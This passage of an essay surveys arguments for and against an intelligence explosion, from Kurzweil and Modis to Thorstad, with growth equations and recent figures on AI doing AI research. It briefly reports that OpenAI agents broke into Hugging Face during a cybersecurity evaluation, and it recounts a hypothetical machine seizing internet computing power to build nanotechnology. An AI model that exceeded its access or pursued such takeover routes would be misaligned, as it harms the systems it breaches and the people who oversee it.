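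Modis's own work on population shows that the rule is too loose to support such a precise limit, because a forecaster can know that growth will stop and still have little idea at what level. He fitted an S-curve to twentieth-century figures and put the ceiling at about 9 billion people. When he fitted another to figures going back to the time of Christ, he got 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. He admitted that the second estimate was very uncertain.

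Modis answered Kurzweil's chain by arguing that a series of small S-curves lies within a larger one that also levels off. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity Extended*, added that growth slows between one curve and the next. In a reply printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil accused him of confusing single technologies with the chain. Kurzweil agreed that the chain has a limit, but placed it where physics would prevent further gains in computing, trillions of times beyond present machines. As Jones said of nanotechnology, what physics permits may still be unlikely. Modis and Kurzweil disagreed about when growth would end, and neither had a reliable way to find out.

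Some of Modis's forecasts have since come due, and in each he expected growth to slow or level off too soon. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion by 2021. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall at 33 percent within ten years, but by 2022 about two-thirds of the world's people were online. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but the economy grew faster in 2023 than in 2013.

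Modis did better with milestones. His data implied that if they kept arriving at an exponential pace, new ones would come in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. His S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he counted no new milestones by the time the exponential trend predicted three. A critic could propose gene editing or language models, since there is no rule for what qualifies, but nobody could find enough milestones to match a rate of one every six days.

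Modis also suggested a reason to distrust both curves. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list of important events will be crowded towards the present. For example, a friend told him he should have included Facebook. If memory explains the crowding, the lists support neither an exponential nor an S-curve, and Kurzweil's most sweeping charts lose their value as evidence.

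### Information and everything else

Kurzweil's replies also narrowed his claim to information technologies. He told Modis that economic output, population and nuclear power were irrelevant because they were not information technologies. He had told Lanier that transport was "resting at the top of an S-curve", explaining that people travel less when they can communicate instead. But in 2001 he had described exponential growth as a feature of every evolutionary process and applied his doubling every decade to all technical progress. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it cannot support the thousandfold increase in progress that he forecast for the twenty-first century.

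Some critics made the broader law sound more extreme than it is. In *Appendix L*, Bess took Kurzweil to mean that progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on, and called the result absurd. Intervals that kept halving would add up to only 28 years, after which progress would be infinite. But Kurzweil's rate of progress doubles every decade. The first twenty years' worth of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000, takes about 12.5 years, the next about 6.6 and the one after that about 4.5. Kurzweil's rate is implausible for technology as a whole, but it never makes progress infinite, because these intervals keep shrinking without adding up to a finite total.

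### More researchers, slower chips

A technology can improve at a steady rate while each improvement becomes harder to achieve. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared the growth of several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research on crops and some diseases had also become less productive. Kurzweil was therefore right that success attracts resources, but the extra chip researchers only maintained the old pace of improvement.

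Even that pace has slowed. Kurzweil had counted on smaller transistors also being faster, but since about 2005 heat has limited most processors to a few billion cycles a second. In 2015 Intel said its doublings were taking about two and a half years. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors, the kind of chip researchers use to train AI, and found that computing speed for the same money had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. That is still exponential growth, but much slower than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001 and expected to become faster still.

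Better software can make up for slower chips. Kurzweil quoted a report written for the US president, which described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 of the speedup, and better algorithms for about 43,000. One problem is not enough to establish how fast software improves in general.

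### The speed-up in AI

The best recent evidence for acceleration comes from AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on mostly software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent, and later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, a level the strongest models reached in 2026.

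Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score had risen about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The index therefore shows one change of pace followed by steady growth, whereas Kurzweil's law predicts that the pace should keep increasing. A point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests, so a steady rise could still have growing effects in the world. Both measures are evidence against the claim that AI progress has been slowing since 2024.

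Rapid progress in one technology does not show that technology in general is accelerating. Nordmann gave the example of the "lab on a chip", a device that makes many measurements from one drop of blood. He argued that doctors could do little with the extra data until other researchers understood disease better. Suppose a diagnosis takes one day of blood analysis and nine days of working out what the results mean. Making the analysis instantaneous would save only a tenth of the time. AI might shorten the other nine days too, since much of that work is thinking, but it could not speed up a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

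### A singularity without general acceleration

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued against Kurzweil that progress was uneven. Progress in transport and energy seemed to him to have slowed, and he doubted that the singularity would arrive before 2045 or even 2300. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Kurzweil treated self-improving AI as just a way to keep his existing curve going. Yudkowsky still accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but rejected Kurzweil's timetable, because he thought Moore's law could not be used to predict when AI would arrive. He also thought that not knowing how to build AI was no evidence that it was far away.

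Other versions of the thesis do not mention general acceleration either. Chalmers defined the singularity without it, and Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, left it out when he summarised Vinge's argument. Under these versions, cars and power stations could stay much as they are until superhuman machines transformed the world.

Vinge made a similar point in his reply to Modis. He said the critical question was how much computing power and software a superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress would reach that level. An S-curve could pass that level before it flattens, so Modis's ceilings would refute Vinge's argument only if they lay below it, and Modis did not establish that they do. Modis thought people would stop wanting faster computers, as they had stopped wanting faster cars, but companies that train AI models have so far bought as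 much computing power as they could get.

Nordmann's criticism is much more damaging to Kurzweil than to Good, because the design of intelligent machines can advance quickly while other fields stand still. The findings of Bloom and colleagues are a more serious problem for Good. If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, machines that take over the research would have to improve at it faster than the problems get harder.

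## Whether intelligence would compound

Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb, opens with the story of how physicists worked out whether a real nuclear reaction would run away. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, somebody asked whether the bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski said they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do the same calculation for a machine that improves itself, and he compared the study of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy.

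### The return on intelligence

A simple equation still helps to show what people were arguing about:

dI/dt = kIʳ

Here I is the intelligence of a machine that works on its own design, dI/dt is how fast that intelligence grows, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r is the return on intelligence, which determines how much faster a more intelligent machine improves. If r is 1, a machine twice as intelligent gains twice as much in the same time. If r is 0.5 it gains only 1.4 times as much, and if r is 1.5 it gains 2.8 times as much.

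Suppose I starts at 1 and k is 0.1. For any r other than 1, the solution is I¹⁻ʳ = 1 + (1 − r)kt. With r = 0.5, after 20 units of time, √I = 1 + (0.5 × 0.1 × 20) = 2, so I is 4. With r = 1, growth is exponential and I is e², or about 7.4, after the same time. With r = 1.5, the solution gives 1/√I = 1 − (0.5 × 0.1 × 20) = 0, which no finite value of I satisfies.

| Return r | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | I after 20 units | Time to reach 1,000 |
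|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 4 | 612 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 69 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | No finite value | 19.4 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so in the last row the machine would reach some limit that the equation leaves out. Yudkowsky later wrote a long report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on "reinvestable returns on cognitive investments". Its announcement, *New report*, frames the question as whether the process would "die out or blow up". In this equation, it blows up whenever r is above 1. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but growth never stops. No value of r produces a ceiling, so a critic who thinks that intelligence has a maximum is making a separate claim.

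A return below 1 does not guarantee slow growth either. With r = 0.5 and k = 10 instead of 0.1, the machine reaches 1,000 in about six units of time. The effect on people would depend heavily on whether those units are days or years.

### Stross and the obedient machine

Charles Stross doubted that anyone would build a machine to which such an equation applied, though he did not dispute the value of r. He wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* in June 2011 because readers of *Accelerando* kept mistaking him for a believer, and he summed up his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist". He admitted that he could not prove there would be no hard takeoff.

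Stross expected any route to superintelligence to pass through human-equivalent AI, which he considered unlikely. He argued that human intelligence arises from human bodies and that evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. He also argued that people who spend a lot of money on a machine want work from it, so they would leave out the need for sleep, laziness, unstable emotions and any motives of its own. He did not want, for example, a self-driving car that argued about where to go or a robot housekeeper that spent its time watching sport on television.

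Stross also saw an ethical obstacle. If a program is conscious, switching it off might be murder, and evolving programs towards consciousness by killing off the failures might be genocide. He thought societies might restrict such research, as they restrict destructive research on human embryos. The novelist Karl Schroeder had suggested avoiding the problem by centring an AI's sense of self on its owner, so that it perceives the owner's needs as its own. Stross used this idea in his novel *Rule 34*, and thought such a machine would be extremely unlikely to make itself more intelligent for its own purposes. He forecast increasingly attentive machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", a phrase that Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quoted the same day.

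The economist Robin Hanson thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, and Stross had recommended a post in which he explained why. But in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, Hanson called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most serious believers would agree that designers would try to make AI helpful and free of human failings. Even if the designers succeeded perfectly, that would not determine k or r, when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, how local the growth will be or how fast the world economy will grow as a result.

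Hanson used "local" to mean growth confined to one project. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the scenario he doubted, in which a small team with one AI system and very few resources by world standards finds a big improvement in software architecture, and the team and its machine then quickly pull ahead. Hanson has long argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations spread over many firms. If he is right, I in the equation should stand for the combined ability of the whole industry. That ability could still compound, but no single machine would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

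Stross may have disagreed with the believers less than his essay suggests. One of Hanson's readers quoted him as writing, "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen." He was tired of fans who demanded to know exactly when they could upload themselves.

Those who took the essay as a serious argument complained that Stross had confused intelligence with consciousness. A machine does not need a sense of self to have a reason to become more intelligent. If its only goal is its owner's health, a more intelligent version would look after the owner better, so Schroeder's design does not rule out self-improvement. Regulation would restrain only the people who obeyed it, and one commenter under the essay said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a humanlike AI tomorrow if they could.

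Michael Anissimov argued that engineers had achieved flight without copying birds. One reply was that nobody had claimed engineers must copy the brain, only that inventing a practical general intelligence from nothing might be harder than learning from the brain how to build one. That was a reasonable guess in 2011, but engineers have since built very capable language models by training simple networks on huge amounts of text, with little help from neuroscience.

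Stross's argument about demand also leaves out AI companies, which want research done and would find a machine that improves AI useful in exactly the sense he meant. They can pay for self-improvement without anybody wanting a machine with human moods. Their agents, which work for hours without supervision, are closer to his tireless servants than to artificial people. He thought such machines would put us at risk only if we had self-destructive impulses. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR reported.

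### Kelly on "thinkism"

In 2008 Kevin Kelly thought it very possible that a machine cleverer than people would exist by 2045, and bet that it would come from Google. But he disputed what would happen next. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he imagined people recognising such a machine on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would change the following day.

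The Singularity Institute had described a scenario in which a machine takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It then emails orders to laboratories that make protein fragments. Two days later a courier delivers the ingredients of a tiny device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work, a mistake he called "thinkism". He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading everything already published and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take months or years, and a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

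Kelly (2017) did not think the machine could avoid physical tests by running its experiments in simulation. A simulation is faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, he argued, and somebody has to check against the real thing whether the omission matters. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

Later work on protein folding, the institute's example, partly supports both sides. From 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold program could accurately predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes or hours, while laboratories had often needed months to determine them. The institute was right that a machine could do this quickly. AlphaFold can replace many experiments, but it learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century, and researchers still have to test its predictions when the details matter.

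Kelly was in effect denying that r is above 1. Suppose progress depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that its speed is the square root of their product. If the pace of experiments stays fixed, a machine four times as intelligent makes progress only twice as fast, which means r = 0.5. If more intelligent machines also run proportionally more experiments, r rises to 1. For r to exceed 1, the machines would also have to become better at choosing experiments, or each discovery would have to make later ones easier.

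His examples, however, mostly concern what a superintelligence could do for medicine or physics. In 2017 he extended the point to AI research itself, writing that new kinds of mind also require data and trial and error. This is true, but most experiments in AI research run on computers. Their length doesn't depend on how fast patients age, and a company can shorten them by buying more chips or writing more efficient programs.

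Waiting for experiments would also slow a takeoff but not prevent it. If each new generation of AI takes six months to train and test, and is 10 percent better than the last, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations, or over 36 years. If each generation is twice as good, it takes ten generations, or five years. Kelly's argument makes a takeoff within days very hard to believe, but most of the people who worried about a takeoff would still have worried about one that took five years.

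### Many kinds of intelligence

Kelly went further in a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel. He attributed five assumptions to people who expect superhuman AI soon: that AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate, that it will become general, that silicon can hold a human intelligence, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He called the expectation a myth, and his main objection was that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

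In his book, Bostrom draws intelligence as a line, with animals low down, people further up and machines beyond them. Kelly compared this to the old view of evolution as a ladder leading to humans. Biologists now draw evolution as a branching tree, on which bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as people have. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each has a different mix of abilities. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Machines already exceed people in arithmetic and memory without exceeding them overall.

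Kelly concluded that people would build hundreds of new kinds of mind, each with strengths and weaknesses, because engineers cannot make one thing best at everything. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task. He expected the same to be true of thinking machines, and compared the result to the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared, rather than to a nuclear explosion.

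He was right that the equation assumes too much by treating I as a single number. The value of r depends on how people choose to score intelligence. In the example with r = 0.5, the score rises from 1 to 4 to 9 over 40 units of time. If researchers used the square root of that score instead, it would rise from 1 to 2 to 3, and the same machine would have r = 0. Statements such as "AI doubles in intelligence every year" therefore mean little without a specified measure of intelligence.

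Much of the forecast does not depend on intelligence being measurable on a single scale. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where they buried acorns, but humans still dominate other animals by being better at a few things that matter for power, such as planning together and making tools. Chalmers's reformulated argument similarly needs only one ability that improves itself and brings others with it. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found Kelly's essay unconvincing and considered it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours. A general machine also would not have to be best at everything, because it could use specialised programs as a person uses a calculator. Machines as a class replaced most human muscle power at work, although no single machine could do every job.

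Kelly's other objections fit awkwardly with the first. He asked why human intelligence might not already be the maximum, since nothing else in the physical world is infinite. But if "smarter" has no meaning, neither does "the maximum", and a finite limit could still be far above the human level. Cegłowski agreed with much of Kelly's conclusion but thought Bostrom was right on this point. He said that someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have supposed that nothing could go faster, because evolution could produce a motorcycle only by first producing people who could build one.

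Kelly also argued that a machine could think in a very human way only if it ran on tissue like ours, because different materials are good at different kinds of computation when time is limited. If he was right, AI would think in alien ways, which he considered its chief benefit. But an alien mind could still be better than people at designing computers.

Kelly looked for evidence that the abilities of AI, and not just the money and computing power spent on it, were growing exponentially, and found none. Kurzweil told him by email that AI improves by levels, and that each added level needs exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms. Kelly noted that steady progress by levels is almost the opposite of an explosion. But whether progress stays steady depends on who does the research. Suppose machines do it, and each level takes twice as much work as the last. If reaching a level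 also doubles the amount of work machines can do in a given time, levels arrive at a steady pace. If it triples that amount, they arrive faster and faster. Kurzweil's answer describes what happened while humans did nearly all the research, and doesn't settle whether progress would speed up once machines do it.

METR later measured an exponential trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which would have given Kelly one example of exponential growth in what AI can do. Even in 2017, he granted that he could be wrong, put the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero, and supported research on making AI friendly. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, saying it was worth some preparation but should not govern all public policy.

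### Cegłowski's premises and objections

Cegłowski addressed Bostrom's argument more directly than Stross or Kelly had. He thought it needed six premises:

1. Minds that can think exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, and engineers could in principle copy its behaviour with electronics.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law stops intelligence at the human level.
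4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work, and redesign itself, at the speed of electronics rather than of human life.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

He largely accepted the first four. His objections mostly concern speed, motivation and what intelligence can achieve. He made them as jokes, and each has to be judged separately.

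Several jokes are about whether intelligence brings power. Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have got his cat into a carrier if it refused, and the able-bodied Einstein could not have done it by intelligence alone. In the 1930s Australian troops with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus. These cases show that intelligence does not bring instant control over a creature that resists. Over a longer period, however, they suggest that it does bring control, and that the animals won at first only because people had not yet found the right method. People decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed, and Australians later killed emus in great numbers by paying bounties for them.

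Cegłowski doubted that a complex mind would have a simple goal such as making paper clips, and thought it might write poems about paper clips instead. He argued that intelligence need not bring any desire to improve oneself or conquer the galaxy, because the cleverest person he had ever met was a room-mate who only smoked cannabis and played *World of Warcraft*. Stross had already answered this argument. Companies pay for machines that work, and they would discard or retrain an idle one. Cegłowski is right that Bostrom cannot deduce a machine's behaviour from its intelligence, but one ambitious machine among many idle ones could cause trouble.

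He also objected that we cannot even build a secure webcam, so nobody could write a flawless moral code for a machine that rewrites itself thousands of times. This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could be made safe. It helps the side he was attacking, because Bostrom's warning would be more urgent if it were true.

The objections that bear on r are better. Cegłowski observed that AI was succeeding by training fairly simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data. He argued that such a network has no part that anyone can adjust repeatedly to make it better at improving itself, just as he could not find the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it until he became the best neurosurgeon in history. He was right about the networks, but Good's machine does not have to operate on itself. It can improve AI the way human researchers do, by writing the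 programs and choosing the data for a successor.

He makes a similar argument about childhood. People need years among other people to become intelligent, and more intelligent animals take longer to grow up, so an AI might need decades of care. Language models, however, learn in weeks or months from what people have already written, and their makers can copy a trained model as often as they like, whereas a human teacher has to start again with each child. Some learning still can't happen faster than events in the real world, as Kelly said.

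Cegłowski's most useful objection draws on the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, whose castaways include a brilliant professor but cannot build a boat. He argued that intelligence is distributed across a whole civilisation, so Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island. Like Hanson's argument about locality, this counts heavily against the idea that a lone machine in a basement could leap ahead of everybody. It is much weaker against a machine owned by a large company, which has access to the civilisation's books, factories and customers. François Chollet, an AI researcher, later made a related argument.

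### Thorstad's academic version

Cegłowski and Kelly wrote for a general audience and did not estimate how fast intelligence would have to grow. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) is entirely about growth. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He is therefore the clearest example of a critic who accepts I and denies that r is above 1.

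Thorstad defined the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for that. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Advocates therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, which occurs when r is above 1. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad examined, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity a few days later, at 18 months.

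Thorstad thought such a claim needed very strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026. The population climbed from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the growth rate then fell, and in 2026 the population is a little over 8 billion.

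Thorstad's main positive evidence was that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. For chips, he relied on Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also pointed to physical limits, bottlenecks, and evidence that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance. He was suspicious of claims that machine intelligence had grown 33 million times in fifty years, which is what 25 doublings of hardware would give, and asked in what sense of "intelligence" that could be true.

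The *Summary* of his paper on a forum for effective altruists notes that even a small fall in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. Gains in the research machines' ability also compound, so the outcome depends on which grows faster. The chip figures are less discouraging than they first appear. Moore's law gave about 21 doublings in those 43 years. If the research needed for a doubling rose 18-fold, each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. Machines whose research output rose by more than 14 percent with each doubling would have sped up the process.

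Nobody knows whether better chips would have that effect on machine researchers. The calculation also leaves out the growing cost of chip factories, and transistors cannot keep shrinking forever. But it shows that r can be above 1 even as problems get harder. Some of Thorstad's critics made the same point with economic models in which the amount of research AI can do for a given price grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. They preferred to count research output rather than intelligence. This also answers part of Kelly's objection, because people can count and pay for a month of a researcher's work.

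The critics also objected that accelerating growth is not so extraordinary, since world economic output may have grown hyperbolically over thousands of years. The history of population weakens this argument, because population growth was part of the same long acceleration but stopped following that pattern within living memory.

Thorstad also argued that Chalmers and Bostrom gave too little support for the growth they predicted. Chalmers had suggested that modest differences in ability can have large effects, as when the difference between Alan Turing and an average person helped produce the computer. One great invention does not show that the thousandth improvement will be as fruitful as the first. But Chalmers's argument requires slower growth than Bostrom's model predicts, because he allows decades. Thorstad calculated that intelligence would increase a thousandfold in twenty years if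 it doubled every two years. This exponential growth (r = 1) would be fast enough for Chalmers if it lasted.

### AI in AI research

By 2026 AI companies were using their models to develop new ones, so outsiders could begin to look for the feedback loop. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September the company said that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

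These are large changes in who does the work, but they imply a smaller change in how fast it gets done. Suppose Claude now instantly does work that used to take 26 percent of research time. The other 74 percent takes as long as before, so research goes at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, machines would have to remove half of the original time. The estimate could be too low if cheap machine labour lets a company try ideas that nobody would have paid people to try.

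Other results suggest that engineering is easier to hand over to AI than the rest of research. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

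If machines were already making AI research much faster, progress in AI should also be getting faster, but Epoch AI's index has risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. The help from AI may still be too small to notice, or it may be large but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of the research, as adding researchers did for Moore's law. Spending on computing has also risen, so it is not possible to tell from the index alone which explanation is right. A company could test them by holding its staff and computing power constant for some months and measuring whether each new model shortened the time needed to produce the next.

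## How the objections of AI researchers differed

Like Thorstad, most of the AI researchers who rejected the singularity argued about how fast machine intelligence could grow. Many of them expected machines to match people one day but doubted that this would happen suddenly or soon. They wrote much less about democracy, human nature or the fear of death. In June 2008, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* printed both kinds of criticism in the special issue that included Jones's article on nanotechnology and Nordmann's on acceleration.

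### One magazine, three questions

The editors had not sought out opponents of the singularity. According to Nanowerk News (2008), most contributors had never publicly accepted or rejected it. Robin Hanson wrote about economics and warned that machines with only human-level intelligence could take people's jobs if they became cheap enough. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi thought that engineers would eventually build a conscious machine. Foresight still found the issue sceptical overall. In the introduction, which kottke.org quoted, the editors presented Jones, Nordmann and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold as the writers who would explain where singularitarians were "myopic".

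Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT and a co-founder of iRobot, rejected the idea that a powerful AI would spring from a sudden technological "big bang". But *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008) accepted that such an AI was possible. Brooks wrote that people are machines made of biomolecules, so engineers who learned the rules of the brain could in principle reproduce those rules in silicon and steel. He believed the result would have emotions and consciousness. He expected the singularity to be "a period, not an event", with machines becoming more intelligent gradually, one generation after another, under the usual commercial pressures.

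Brooks pointed to four abilities that no machine yet had and that he thought a true general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought building a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred. He strongly suspected that it would not happen before 2030, and he allowed that some part of intelligence might not be computation at all. At a conference on the singularity in 2007, he had asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed anything unexpected emerging in its enormous network of computers, and Norvig said it had not.

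Nordmann argued that singularitarians "have gotten away with it" because experts increasingly have to trust one another. An electronics engineer is suspicious of extraordinary claims about electronics, but in a joint project with physiologists and economists, she cannot check their claims and badly wants them to be true. Nordmann thought that modest researchers drew one another into overambitious funding schemes in this way. A working AI would not refute him, because people can trust one another too easily and still turn out to be right.

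Jones used physics and cell biology to assess whether engineers could build the tiny robots that Kurzweil had promised. A reader could agree with Nordmann, Brooks and Lanier, but the three men wanted different things. Nordmann wanted societies to debate the technologies they already had. Brooks wanted to keep building robots, and dreamed of making one that people would feel bad about switching off, which Lanier would have considered a disaster.

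Brooks was in some ways closer to Kurzweil than to his fellow critics. He expected people to put sensors and prosthetics into their own bodies and merge with their machines, and he concluded that we need not fear machines because we would always be a step ahead of them. This conclusion is the weakest part of his article, because a company can copy a better program onto a million computers in a day, while a better implant needs clinical trials and then surgery on each person who wants one. His argument that change would be gradual is also not very reassuring, because he did not say how long a generation of machines would last, and a gradual process could still be over quickly if generations became shorter.

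Vinge wrote the last piece in the issue. He agreed with Nordmann that anyone who uses trends to make outright forecasts invites embarrassment, and with Brooks that a serious mistake about the nature of thought could stop the whole enterprise. He then borrowed an image from Hanson, in which the tasks that only humans can do are dry land and the machines are a rising sea. The land had shrunk from a continent to an archipelago, and Vinge asked whether any of the islands was safe. Brooks had named four tasks that machines still could not do in 2008, but he never claimed that they would always be beyond machines.

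The *Spectrum* issue also carried short comments from well-known technologists, some of whom gave little argument for their opinions. Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil had extended into a forecast, called himself a sceptic and added, "I don't know why I feel that way." The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, because life and intelligence were more complex than singularitarians seemed to believe. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta was designing a computer memory system based on the human neocortex, argued that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially, and that those resources always run out. He also thought intelligence depended largely on experience and training, which take time. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly, but without runaway growth.

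Brooks's own estimates became longer. *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (2014) quotes him as saying that a malevolent AI with a will of its own would most likely take centuries, because it would need to understand the world directly, handle objects better than people can, and understand humans well enough to outwit them. The same post claims that all of 95 predictions since 1950 had put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, although Armstrong and Sotala had found that only about a third of them did. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks wrote that he usually expected human-level AI to take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert did. He admitted that he already held this belief when he found the analogy for it. He told Martin Ford, who interviewed AI researchers for a book, that nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect. Insects are a fair standard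 for robots that must navigate the world, but a program does not need an insect's abilities to write software or deceive someone by email.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 prominent researchers as participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman. After months of discussion by email and telephone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for altering genes, and the chairs wanted to recall that example of scientists taking responsibility for their work. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their research, but the AI researchers saw no comparable emergency and openly called the pace of their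 field somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One of its three groups suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable, but the interim report does not include that explanation. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms. If they were right that the term needed a better definition, it was too early to reassure the public, even though the panel could reasonably doubt every version it knew of.

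The panel was more useful on narrower questions. It recommended research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, to reduce unexpected behaviour. A second group wanted defences in place before anyone used malicious software to learn about particular people over a long period and then act against them. A third group considered who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces that much longer project back to the panel.

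About five years later, in slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described a quick change in mood. A good fraction of AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, he wrote, and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machines had at last begun to see and hear. For decades researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that some other system would supply the perceptions. Once one did, they could use all that earlier work.

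The success came from deep learning, which trains networks of simple artificial neurons in many layers. Selman pointed out that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Nobody had foreseen this, and many researchers had given up on such networks. He took the success of deep learning as evidence for Moravec's view that progress in AI depended mostly on better hardware.

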